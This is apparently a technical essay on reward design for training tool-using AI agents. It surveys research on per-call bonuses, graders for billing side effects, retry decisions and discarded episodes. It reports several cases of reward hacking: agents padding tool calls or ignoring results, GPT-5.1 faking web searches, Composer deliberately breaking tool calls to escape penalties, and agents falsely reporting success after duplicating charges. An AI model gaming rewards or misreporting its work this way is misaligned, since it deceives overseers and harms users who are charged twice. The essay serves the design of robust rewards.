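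The figure of 49.6 per cent fits this explanation, but it includes all calls to a tool that the agent had already used, whatever the arguments. Those include new guesses and legitimate calls, such as looking up a second compound, so the figure does not measure how often the agent repeated an identical call.

One of the precision-aware rewards also fails to penalise repeats. It compares only the set of tool names, so calling a correct tool five times scores the same as calling it once. Yet the agent trained on it repeated tools least of all, in 0.6 per cent of calls, perhaps because guessing new arguments could not raise the score. An auditor shouldn't rely on this, because a longer run or a different task might give the agent a reason to repeat calls, and a set-based measure would not penalise them. A list-based measure can penalise repeats because it counts every call.

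Measuring precision requires a reference solution for every task, and an agent that finds a different valid route loses points. It also penalizes agents for recovering from errors. Suppose an agent needs three calls, and one of them fails once before succeeding. If the failed call counts, the agent has made four calls and its F1 falls from 1 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

A model can match the reference calls and still answer the question wrongly. In their full recipe, Dariani and colleagues followed the warm-up with reinforcement learning on list-based F1. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, this last stage raised the tool score from 94.8 to 95.9, while the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5 to 64 per cent. The fall was 11 questions out of 200, which could be chance, and the two Qwen models improved on both measures, but nothing in the reward would have prevented it.

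The obvious fix is to score the answer as well, which one of the four rewards did. Half of that reward depended on whether the final answer contained every value the tools had returned, digit for digit. The agent reported 92 per cent of numeric values to within 1 per cent, but only 57 per cent matched exactly, so a checker for numerical results needs a tolerance. The exact-match term mostly added noise, and this version of the reward was the least stable in training.

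### Bonuses for using a tool at all

Paying the bonus at most once per episode, and only if the answer is correct, rules out both endless calling and padding. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested a bonus of this kind on a model that answers questions about the positions of objects in photographs. The model's one tool zooms in on part of the image. With $\lambda$ as the size of the bonus, the reward is

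$$r = \text{correct} + \lambda \times \text{correct} \times \text{used the tool}$$

where "correct" and "used the tool" are each 1 or 0.

With the bonus, the share of episodes that used the tool rose from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent. Accuracy ended at 59.9 per cent, against 59.2 per cent for a version trained without the bonus. On a separate test of depth perception, the bonus version scored 74.5 per cent and the other 76.7 per cent, both below the model's 77.6 per cent before this training. Kim and colleagues also found that, partway through training, the bonus version zoomed in about three times as often per question as the other. Its crops of a given image overlapped just as much, so it was looking more often at the same places.

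The bonus raised tool use so effectively partly because Kim and colleagues trained with DAPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal. A question that the model always answers correctly would drop out of training without the bonus. If some episodes used the tool and others didn't, the bonus makes their rewards differ, so the group stays in training and reinforces only tool use.

A drop in tool use is a poor reason to start rewarding tool calls. Without the bonus, tool use fell to about 2 per cent while accuracy rose. Early practice with the tool may still have helped a little, because a version that could never use it reached only 58.1 per cent accuracy. The best version, at 62.9 per cent, had no tool bonus. Its training objective encouraged varied output whenever variety fell below a target, and its tool use still dropped to 3 per cent.

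### Calls made for show

A reward can also encourage calls whose results the agent ignores. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They studied research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources and are typically rewarded in training for correct formatting and correct answers. They define an agent as hacking if it earns high rewards but changing the tools' results would not change its reasoning.

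They retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The retrained agent sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the browser that opens the pages a search finds. Search snippets might have been enough, but by the paper's model-graded accuracy, the agent did worse than the original DeepResearcher on five of seven question sets, so it wasn't getting much from the extra tools.

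In a more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's result with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next step. They describe this behavior as typical, but they show only one example and don't report how often it happened. The test is easy to repeat in any environment with a harness that can replace a tool's result.

To address this, Ma and colleagues make the agent state, after each result, whether it was helpful and which documents it is relying on. A program checks that the cited documents exist. In a sample of steps, the program also replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and rewards the agent if its confidence that the result was helpful goes down. A further reward, which fades as accuracy improves, is given for answers that the cited evidence supports. The resulting agent scored 67.2 per cent on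 the question set HotpotQA, against 61.7 for the retrained DeepResearcher, and 78.0 against 67.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the result was the word "content", the agent marked it as unhelpful and tried another tool. The method also needs a second model to judge the support for each answer, extra computation for the swapped results, and a set of example episodes, which GPT-5 wrote.

The citation score is an average over steps, so fifteen well-cited calls score no higher than one such call, which is a good guard against padding. However, the score still rewards making at least one call. An agent that answers immediately gets a citation score of 0, while one that makes a needless search and correctly labels it unhelpful gets 1. Because this score is a third of the total reward, the needless search adds a third of a point.

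GPT-5.1 also made tool calls for show after its release. OpenAI found that the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, OpenAI attributes this to a bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use" during training. This "calculator hacking", as the company called it, made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at deployment. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how OpenAI found the behavior. The company took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, replaced the original reply with one from a newer model, and scanned the new replies with automated monitors.

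The quoted passage doesn't show the faulty reward or compare the run with one that lacked the bug, so the causal claim rests on OpenAI's diagnosis. The diagnosis is plausible, and OpenAI could inspect the training code. Nobody intended to reward web calls, so a review of the reward as designed would have missed the problem. Builders have a better chance of catching it if they log each component of the reward for a sample of episodes and read those episodes alongside the numbers.

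### Paying only for the result

A builder might decide not to reward calls at all. Zhao and colleagues argue for this in *MUA-RL*. They trained customer-service agents for simulated shops and airlines, with another language model playing the customer. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within the rules and 0 otherwise. They argue that rewards for formatting, matching tool names or successful calls can discourage trial and error, and that an agent can exploit such rewards without solving the task. A reward that depends only on the result leaves the agent free to try, fail and try again.

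Zhao and colleagues' training runs showed no sign of runaway calling. Episodes had a cap of 30 turns, and the average length rose at first, then settled at 21 to 23. The agents also made less use of three general-purpose tools: a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts and a transfer to a human. On retail tasks from a standard benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's success rate from 58.2 to 67.3 per cent. But the researchers never trained a version that rewarded calls, so their results show that an outcome reward can work, not whether it works better than a reward for calls. They also didn't report how often agents repeated a call.

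Zhao and colleagues' setup illustrates two drawbacks of an outcome reward. First, the signal is sparse. With their groups of eight, a success rate of 5 per cent would leave about two groups in three with no successes ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), giving the model nothing to learn from. They dealt with this by first training the model on about 2,000 example conversations. Second, the reward depends entirely on what the checker tests. The original benchmark also required agents to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, but Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement from training because it got in the way of learning to use the tools. An agent that updates the database correctly but doesn't tell the customer these facts therefore gets the full reward.

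Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the opposite result with outcome rewards. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. When the reward was only the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, the model searched far more than it needed to, often with nearly identical queries, and its accuracy didn't improve. Verma thinks this happens because an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches gradually rises unless something counteracts it.

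The evidence for this is thin. Verma gives no call counts and stopped the run after about 600 steps. A more direct test removed only the penalty on the number of calls from a fuller reward, but it was paused at around step 250 without a usable result. Still, the explanation is consistent with the chemistry runs, where unpenalized calls multiplied as soon as guessing could raise the score.

These runs and the image model, whose tool use fell to 2 per cent, suggest that an outcome reward doesn't consistently raise or lower the number of calls, because it reinforces whatever accompanies success. If one more search raises the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 61 per cent, training favors the search, since the extra call carries no penalty. Tool use can dwindle if the model does as well without the tool.

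Verma responded by adding terms for behavior to the reward, which became a weighted sum of the answer score, a bonus for answers whose words appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of calls, redundant queries and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while the training score rose to about 0.50. By step 1,302 the run had collapsed into overlong output, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent a second collapse.

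The book's timeline shows this agent making about one query per question at step 1,000, although Verma describes it as having learned to search a lot. The agent was more likely earning points for answers that looked grounded while avoiding the penalties for calls. The size of the drop is also uncertain if it comes from the project's early evaluations, which used only about 36 questions per dataset.

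The fix was to make the behavioral terms depend on being right. With $f$ as the answer score, from 0 to 1, and $a$ as the sum of the behavioral terms, the new reward is

$$r = f + g(f)\,a, \qquad g(f) = \frac{f}{1+e^{-f}}$$

The gate $g$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and that a version without the gate did not fail outright but performed worse. The gate only helps if some answers are at least partly right, because if nearly every answer scores 0, the behavioral terms vanish and the reward becomes sparse again.

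Verma's gate would not stop a per-call bonus from rewarding padding. In the billing example, with $f = 1$ for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the gate cuts the reward for endless calling from 1.6 to 0. But the padded solution still earns more than the honest one, at $1 + 0.73 \times 1.5$, or 2.10, compared with $1 + 0.73 \times 0.3$, or 1.22. The image model's bonus was also conditional on a correct answer, and usage still reached 100 per cent.

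The gate also removes the penalties whenever the answer is wrong. An agent that fails a question after sixteen searches scores 0, the same as one that fails after a single search, so repeated calls are again unpenalized on questions it can't yet answer. Repeated searches mostly waste computing time, but each repeated `create_charge` call charges another 40 dollars, and an outcome reward reflects that only if the checker counts the charges.

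## Scoring side effects so that duplicates count

If the checker doesn't count charges, a careful agent can score lower than a careless one. Suppose the first `create_charge` call times out, but half the time the charge went through anyway. One agent immediately calls `create_charge` again without checking. Another calls `list_charges` first and charges again only if the list is empty. Passing the checker earns a reward of 1, and the extra look-up reduces the reward by 0.02.

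| Checker requires | Retries blindly | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one charge | 1 | 0.98 |
| Exactly one charge | 0.5 | 0.98 |

These scores are calculated, not observed in training. The calculation assumes no late commits, an up-to-date charge list, a second call that always works, and no penalty for the retry itself. If the retry also carried a 0.02 penalty, the average scores in the top row would be 0.98 and 0.97, with blind retrying still ahead.

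If the charge went through with probability $p$ and a look-up lowers the reward by $c$, the exact checker gives an average reward of $1-p$ for blind retrying and $1-c$ for looking up the charge first. Looking first therefore scores higher whenever $p > c$, which here means the charge went through in more than one timeout in fifty, but it never scores higher under the loose checker.

Even with the exact checker, GRPO can reinforce the wrong behavior if all the episodes in a group share the same hidden outcome. They share it when the builder ties the fault to the task's random seed. For example, in a group of four, two agents might retry blindly and two might check first.

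| Hidden outcome | Rewards, blind | Rewards, checking | Mean advantage, blind | Mean advantage, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge went through in all four | 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.98 | −1 | +1 |
| Charge never ran in all four | 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.98 | +1 | −1 |
| One of each for both strategies | 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.98 | −0.56 | +0.56 |

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the 0.02 gained by skipping a look-up as much weight as the double charge, so groups of the first two kinds cancel out. If fewer than half of the timeouts hide a completed charge, training on such groups favors blind retrying, even though blind retrying has the lower average score. Drawing the hidden outcome separately for each episode fixes this. So does dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, which makes the advantages 0.49 in groups where a retry causes a double charge and 0.01 in groups where it only avoids a look-up. The simplest fix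 is not to penalize look-ups.

No published training run appears to compare the two checkers on duplicate actions. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a reward for correct answers alone, a related result that shows overuse of tools but not duplication of their effects. A direct test could borrow its design from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), in which Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained models on authorization decisions with seven deliberately weakened verifiers, including one that scored only the outcome. An exact verifier also scored every episode, so any gap between the two scores was visible. For billing, the builder would train on the loose checker and also log the true number of charges.

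### What each grader misses

A builder can have the grader test whether the required effect exists, compare the final database state with a correct one, or keep an effect ledger. The table shows how each grader would treat five billing episodes that contain a mistake or a gamble.

| What happened | Existence test | Final-state comparison | Effect ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two charges, both still standing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
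| Two charges, one later refunded | Pass | Depends on the records | Fail |
| The right charge, plus one on another customer's account | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| One charge, with a second still in flight | Pass | Pass, if graded at once | Pass, if graded at once |
| A blind retry after a charge that never ran | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A final-state comparison can miss a double charge that was later refunded, whereas a ledger still counts both charges. If the refund only marks the extra charge as refunded, its record remains and the comparison fails the episode, but a checker that compares account balances finds a match and passes it. The agent can hide duplicate posts and table rows more easily, by deleting them. A final-state comparison also misses anything stored outside the tables it compares, such as a second emailed receipt if the builder left out the mail server.

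For each required effect, Li counts how many times it was executed and how many copies remain at the end. Task success depends on the remaining copies, and exactly-once success also requires that the effect was not executed too many times. A reward can use both counts. If a double charge scores 0 even when the agent refunds it, the agent has no reason to issue the refund. A builder could give 1 for a single charge, 0.3 for a double charge that the agent refunds and 0 for one it leaves in place. Retrying blindly and refunding any double charge would then average at most 0.65, still well below the score for checking first.

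Each ledger entry should also record whether the agent, the harness or the network issued the request, so that the agent isn't penalized for repeats it didn't issue. The agent's own report can't replace the ledger, because agents reported success in 90 per cent of the LIMBO episodes in which they duplicated something.

For the case in the last row of the table, the ledger records what happened but not whether the agent had good reason to expect it.

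### How current environments grade extra writes

Many environments for customer-service agents descend from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gives a reward of 1 only if the final database is identical to the single correct one and the agent's replies contain the required information. An extra record would fail the episode, but the agent has few chances to create one. The tools are deterministic functions, so a call doesn't leave its outcome in doubt. The retail rules also allow only one cancellation or modification of a pending order, and one return or exchange of a delivered one. An agent trained on τ-bench would therefore get little practice at avoiding duplicates.

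*SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents by reinforcement learning, using the unmodified evaluator from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The evaluator has five pass-or-fail components, and the reward is the product of those that a given task selects. One component replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the environment and compares the resulting database with the agent's. Another checks that the agent made the required writes with the correct arguments, but an agent that made them twice would also pass. Anyone reusing this evaluator should therefore ensure that every task with writes selects the database comparison.

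*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses a simple fix for the refund loophole. Its environment compares final states but offers no operation that restores an earlier one, so an agent can't erase a duplicate before grading. The drawback for training is that the agent also can't learn to repair its mistakes.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, runs unit tests on the final database that also catch unintended changes. In their own environment, EffectWorld, every tool declares what it reads and writes and whether it is idempotent. A verifier replays the agent's calls and fails the episode if the agent repeated a non-idempotent write or changed anything outside the task. This doesn't require a hand-written test for each task. But a rule against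 repeated calls is too strict for tools that can fail, because retrying a charge that never ran repeats the call without charging twice.

Kovalenko and Redchych used the verifier to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as a reward. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Further training against verified mistakes, including duplicate writes, did no better than more training on good examples.

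Other environments combine several signals in a reinforcement-learning reward. *EnvFactory* (2026) rewards matching the reference calls and matching the final database, and penalizes long call sequences. In its tests on a function-calling benchmark, weighting the two matches equally worked best, and using either alone did worse. The comparison didn't measure duplicates, so it is only weak evidence about how to grade them.

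*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's environment for customer-support agents, in which an outcome check compares actions as a multiset, a collection in which repeats count, so two identical refunds don't match one. The environment also compares the number of records at the start and end, to catch records that the agent shouldn't have created. A separate penalty for redundant calls applies only if an earlier identical call succeeded. A retry after a timeout therefore isn't penalised as redundant, even if the first attempt went through, and the other two checks have to catch the duplicate. Arora and colleagues added checks on the agent's conduct after finding that, with outcome rewards alone, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40 per cent of the episodes that earned positive reward. They don't report how often duplicates occurred.

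*Agent World Model* (2026) also compares the database before and after each episode, but a language model judge makes the final decision because the synthetic environments sometimes time out or execute only part of a request. The judge can avoid penalizing an agent for a broken environment, but a lenient judge can also excuse a double charge. It would be safer to use the ledger, not the judge, to decide whether there were duplicates.

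Among these environments, *ARE* (2025) comes closest to training on a ledger. It simulates phone apps such as email, a calendar and shopping, and its verifier compares the agent's whole sequence of writes with a reference sequence. The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as often as the reference did, so an agent that sends an extra copy of an email fails at this step. It then matches the writes one by one. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model compares free text. Reads are unrestricted. An agent fails if it puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, even though the final calendar is right.

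The ARE verifier agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 episodes, and 99 per cent of the episodes it passed were real successes. For a language model judging alone, the figures were 72 and 53 per cent. When the developers used the verifier in reinforcement-learning experiments, agents found ways to hack it, so the developers added a check that the agent's messages make sense overall. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark built on ARE, offers the verifier as a component for training in other environments.

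However, ARE's verifier counts calls rather than the effects a ledger would record. The two counts differ exactly when tools are unreliable. For example, two `create_charge` calls with the same key create one charge, but a single call creates two charges if the network delivers it twice. Anyone who adds timeouts to such an environment should count executed writes instead of calls, or the verifier will fail correct retries.

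### When a retry is justified

To judge a retry fairly, a grader has to consider what else could have been true when the agent made it. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026), which Li describes, does this with pairs of software-engineering tasks built from 81 templates. The agent sees the same timeout in both tasks of a pair, but the action took effect in only one. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key.

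Liu and colleagues extended this design in RetryBench by adding requests still in flight and reads that are out of date. Their rule permits a retry $a$ in two situations:

$$\text{AdmitRetry}(a) = \text{ProtectedReplay}(a)\ \lor\ \forall w \in W:\ \text{Terminal}(w) \land \text{EffectFree}(w)$$

$W$ is the set of hidden worlds consistent with the tool's contract and everything the agent has observed. The left-hand condition holds if the retry uses the original call's key, operation and payload, and the service still honors that key. The right-hand condition holds if, in every world in $W$, the original request has ended and had no effect. An empty charge list doesn't establish this if the original request could still commit later. If $W$ is empty, the observations contradict the contract, and the agent should reject the inconsistency rather than treat it as permission to retry.

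RetryBench applies this rule to a single decision. The model sees a timeout and a read that found nothing, then chooses what to do. The simulator replays the choice in three worlds, lets any pending request finish, and counts the effects.

| Choice | Justified retry? | Original never ran | Original still in flight | Original ran, read is stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect | 1 effect | 1 effect |
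| Retry with a different key or none | No | 1 effect | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Leave it unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |
| Declare it done | Not a retry | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |

The benchmark scores justification, effects and completion separately. Leaving the task unresolved never counts as completing it, even if the original request goes through.

In the main study, the prompt stated the contract, gave the original key and, in three of four versions, showed a second key that offered no protection. Those three versions differed only in how they described the second key. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly reused the original key in all 40 decisions when no second key was shown, and in 39 of 40 when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string". When it was labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with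 the wrong key in 11 and left the other 19 unresolved. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the original key every time.

The effect on Luna held up when Liu and colleagues reworded the descriptions. Across three new phrasings of each kind, Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the text suggested a recovery key and in 113 of 120 when the text was neutral. The phrase "recovery key" hints that the key is for recovery, so Luna wasn't reacting only to formatting. Still, careless wording in a tool description can produce duplicates even when the contract is complete and correct.

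In a second study, the models got no key and little information about how reliable the read was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of actions than when it came later. A builder who measures retry rates before and after training should keep the order of actions fixed or average over several orders.

These results all come from four synthetic tasks with one decision each, and behavior over a full episode can be quite different. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the task unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could keep acting, the same model duplicated the write in 65 per cent of late-commit episodes.

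### Why a lucky retry should score less

When the prompt offered Luna a "Candidate recovery key", it made 40 decisions, each replayed in three worlds. Of the 120 replays, 41 ended with exactly one effect and the task complete. Eleven of those 41 were retries with the wrong key in the world where the original had never run. A score based only on the ledger would give these 11 full marks, even though the same decisions, made on the same evidence, created duplicates in the other two worlds.

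If the hidden outcomes vary across training episodes, a blind retry's average reward reflects its risk, but that average depends on the mix of faults the builder chose, as with late commits. When RetryBench's three worlds are equally likely and no key is available, a reward for ending with exactly one effect and a completed task averages 1/3 for a blind retry and 2/3 for declaring the charge done. Training on this reward would teach the agent to claim success without evidence.

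Scoring each decision by its worst result removes this dependence on the mix:

$$r = \min_{w \in W} r_w$$

A retry with the original key scores 1. A blind retry and an unfounded claim of success both score 0, because each fails in at least one world. A small reward, such as 0.1, for honestly leaving the outcome unresolved is then enough to make that the best choice when no safe retry exists. With average scoring, this reward would have to exceed 2/3 to beat declaring success, and a reward that high could lead the agent to give up on tasks it could finish.

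Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, show why the set of worlds must include one in which nothing happened. They gave 15 open-weight models an ambiguous reply to a write on 12 tasks. When the write had taken effect, the agents completed 67 of 180 episodes, close to the 70 of 180 with clear replies. When it had not, they completed only 14. In 235 of the 310 episodes in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent did not successfully check the relevant state or retry. A reward based only on the world where the write succeeded would hardly have penalized this passivity.

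Under the worst-case rule, if a tool accepts no key and sets no limit on late commits, an empty read-back never justifies a retry, however unlikely a duplicate is. That is sensible for a 40-dollar charge but less so for an alert to an on-call engineer, where a second message is a nuisance and a missing one could be serious. When an omission is worse than a duplicate, a builder could set $r_w$ to 0.8 for a duplicate and 0 for an omission. A blind retry would then score 0.8 in the worst case and become the right choice.

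Using the rule as a reward requires a machine-readable contract for each tool and a record of what the agent had seen before it acted. Together, these determine $W$. If an authoritative status query shows that the original request failed permanently, $W$ shrinks to worlds in which a retry is safe. A useful check therefore raises the score the agent can reach, even though the rule gives no bonus for checking.

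The simulator must also be able to restore an episode at the moment of decision with a different hidden outcome. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) did this in AppWorld, restarting episodes midway with every combination of a success or failure message and a write that had or hadn't taken effect. All 260 test restores were exact, and the study then ran 1,040 continuations. Doing this for every timeout in training would take a lot of compute, because the agent may see different things under each hidden outcome after its decision, so the model has to write a separate continuation for each. RetryBench avoids this by scoring only the decision, which needs no further text from the model but doesn't measure how well the agent would recover later.

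A reward that takes the minimum over several worlds has worked in training on a different problem. *EnvLunch* (2026) gave an agent a database and the final result of a hidden series of operations, and trained it to recover operations that produce that result. The reward depended on agreement with the hidden operations in all of several altered copies of the database. Without the copies, the agent stopped querying the database and wrote the known answer into its code. Its accuracy on held-out tasks fell from 28.1 per cent before training to 16.8, whereas training with the copies raised it to 46.1. A blind retry exploits a single-world reward in a similar way, since it only has to be right in the world that the grader runs.

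## Deciding what failed and invalid calls count for in training

Some episodes end without a fair score because the agent writes a tool call that the harness can't parse, the episode hits its time limit, or the sandbox (the isolated machine that runs the agent's commands) crashes. Training teams often discard such episodes as noise. This does little harm unless the agent can influence which episodes they discard. In that case, training can teach it to fail in whatever way gets the episode discarded, because a discarded episode never earns a bad score.

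### How Composer learned to break its own calls

Jackson and colleagues describe how the coding model Composer learned to emit invalid tool calls while Cursor was training it on live use. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and can ship a new version every five hours. The training pipeline discarded examples with an invalid call, so the model could avoid a negative reward by emitting one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

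In a second case, the pipeline discarded nothing, but part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't punish it for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function.

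Cursor hasn't published how often Composer broke its calls, how that rate changed after the fix, what the quirk was, or which algorithm its live training uses. Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke calls "deliberately", but they show no transcripts to support that word. Cursor also did no parallel run without the discarding rule. Still, Cursor could inspect its own pipeline, and simple arithmetic predicts the same behavior.

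### When a discarded episode beats an honest attempt

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the training program subtracts the average reward over all tasks from every reward. If the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time overall, this baseline is 0.4. On a task that the agent solves 20 per cent of the time, valid attempts earn −0.6 on average, so their average advantage is −1.0. If an episode with a broken call is discarded, it contributes 0. If the broken call is scored as a failure, its advantage is −1.4.

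Let $x$ be the probability that the agent breaks a call on this task. The expected update to the log-odds of breaking it is proportional to

$$x(1-x)\,(A_{\text{broken}} - A_{\text{valid}})$$

If the pipeline discards broken calls, the difference in brackets is +1.0, so training makes them more frequent. Cursor's fix scores them as failures, which changes the difference to −0.4 and makes broken calls rarer.

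For a task with success rate $p$ and a baseline $b$, valid attempts have an average advantage of $2p-1-b$. Getting the episode discarded is better whenever

$$p < \frac{1+b}{2}$$

With a baseline of 0.4, the threshold is 70 per cent, the same as the average success rate. The agent therefore gains by breaking calls on harder-than-average tasks and loses by breaking them on easier ones, which matches what Cursor saw.

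The threshold can also rise. Suppose the agent solves half the tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. Once it makes invalid calls on all the harder tasks, only the easier ones count toward the baseline. The baseline rises to 0.8, and the average reward on the training dashboard doubles. The threshold is then 90 per cent, so the agent also benefits from avoiding a new task that it would solve 80 per cent of the time.

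GRPO computes a separate baseline for each task. If the pipeline removes broken episodes before computing it, the advantages of the remaining episodes average zero. An honest attempt then does as well on average as a discarded one, which largely removes the incentive to break calls. Cursor's live training may not have had this protection, since a real user's request normally gets only one answer, with no group to compare it to. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several attempts per prompt in Cursor's simulated training.

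The table gives $A_{\text{broken}} - A_{\text{valid}}$ for the task with a 20 per cent success rate when the agent breaks one attempt in ten. Where the number is positive, training favors breaking calls. The figures omit GRPO's division by $\sigma$.

| Treatment of broken episodes | One baseline of 0.4 for all tasks | Separate baseline per task |
|---|---|---|
| Discard completely | +1.0 | 0 |
| Count as failures in the baseline, but leave out of the update | +1.0 | −0.04 |
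| Count as failures in both | −0.4 | −0.4 |

### Why a per-task baseline can still leak

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the table's three treatments, using a per-task baseline. The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without tools, and the failures were answers cut off at a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When cut-off answers counted as failures, they became rarer. When the training program discarded them completely, their share rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, though the answers that finished became more accurate. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update but still counting them in the baseline gave results in between.

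The derivation predicts no push when whole episodes are discarded, so it must be missing something. One likely gap is that the baseline is fixed for the task, while the agent's chance of success changes during the episode. Suppose half of all attempts start well and succeed 90 per cent of the time, and half start badly and succeed 10 per cent of the time. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, the average reward is 0. After a bad start, carrying on has an average advantage of −0.8, while getting the episode discarded has an advantage of 0.

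If the agent learns to quit after every bad start, only good starts remain, and the baseline rises to 0.8. Continuing after a bad start then averages −1.6. Training also stops discouraging bad starts, because good starts and discarded bad starts now both average 0.

Evidence on long answers fits this explanation. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that when its developers raised the length limit during training, failing answers grew much faster than successful ones and often hit the limit first. A rule that discards overlong episodes therefore discards mostly failures.

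Discarding only failures is even riskier. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) filters out an episode if its answer is wrong and none of its tool calls worked. The rationale is that the reasoning in such an episode isn't based on anything the environment returned, so training on it could reinforce hallucination. In the paper's tests, the full filtering method did better than filtering on format alone.

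But suppose an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time with working tools, and 10 per cent of the time if it breaks every call and guesses. Wrong guesses don't count in training, while right ones keep their full reward. While such guesses are rare, the per-task baseline is about −0.6, so guessing has an average advantage of $0.1 \times 1.6 = +0.16$, against 0 for using the tools properly. If wrong guesses counted, guessing would have an average advantage of −0.2. The rule therefore favors guessing, even though it works half as often. Again, this is only an incentive, and no one has reported this behavior from the method.

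### Episodes that run too long

Published training recipes differ on whether to learn from episodes that hit a limit. Training for DeepSWE, a coding agent described in the documentation for the rLLM training framework, leaves out episodes that time out or exceed the length limit. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* also filters out over-long episodes, with limits of 200 turns and 3,600 seconds for its coding agent. *Video-o3* (2026) multiplies the advantage of an over-limit episode by zero but still counts its reward in the baseline. Cursor's simulated training and the final Skywork recipe keep over-long episodes in the update.

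The argument for leaving out unfinished episodes is that an agent cut off at turn 200 may have been close to a solution, and punishing it discourages long work. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions by searching the web, offers some support. It counted unfinished episodes in the baseline but not in the update. Treating them as ordinary negative examples instead lowered the score on all four groups of test questions. The largest drop was on WebWalkerQA, from 0.474 to 0.432. The other three drops were under 0.02 and could easily be noise.

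However, several studies found that leaving cut-off outputs out of training makes outputs longer. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study on training coding models, leaving out more of them made length grow faster toward the limit, and leaving out 30 per cent had about the same effect on growth as leaving out all of them. Performance reached its first peak sooner, but the peak was lower. As a compromise, the paper leaves out only some cut-off outputs, and none that end in repetition. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that leaving out cut-off outputs had clear benefits at a limit of 8,000 tokens but led to longer responses at 20,000.

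Skywork's developers saw no lasting benefit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, all three treatments reached the same accuracy on competition mathematics. In their main run, which penalized cut-off answers, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while accuracy stayed comparable.

Leaving out episodes that exceed a limit also lets a tool-using agent hide failures by repeating calls. If the billing environment leaves out episodes longer than 16 steps, an agent that has double-charged the customer can keep calling `list_charges` until the episode is excluded. It is safer to count these episodes as failures and set the limit high enough that successful attempts rarely reach it. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose their limits this way in *Explore More, Drift Less*, using the length of successful attempts at hard tasks in a pilot run. Their token limit then cut off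 only 0.18 per cent of training episodes on average.

### Counting, excluding and re-running

Counting every broken episode as a failure stops the agent from avoiding a penalty by breaking the episode, but it can also penalize good work when the infrastructure fails. GRPO makes this worse on tasks the agent almost always solves. Pu and colleagues show that a lone success in a group of $n$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$. By symmetry, a lone failure gets $-\sqrt{n-1}$. In their groups of 32, one server crash among 31 successes would give the crashed episode an advantage of −5.6, even if the agent did everything right, while each success would get only +0.18.

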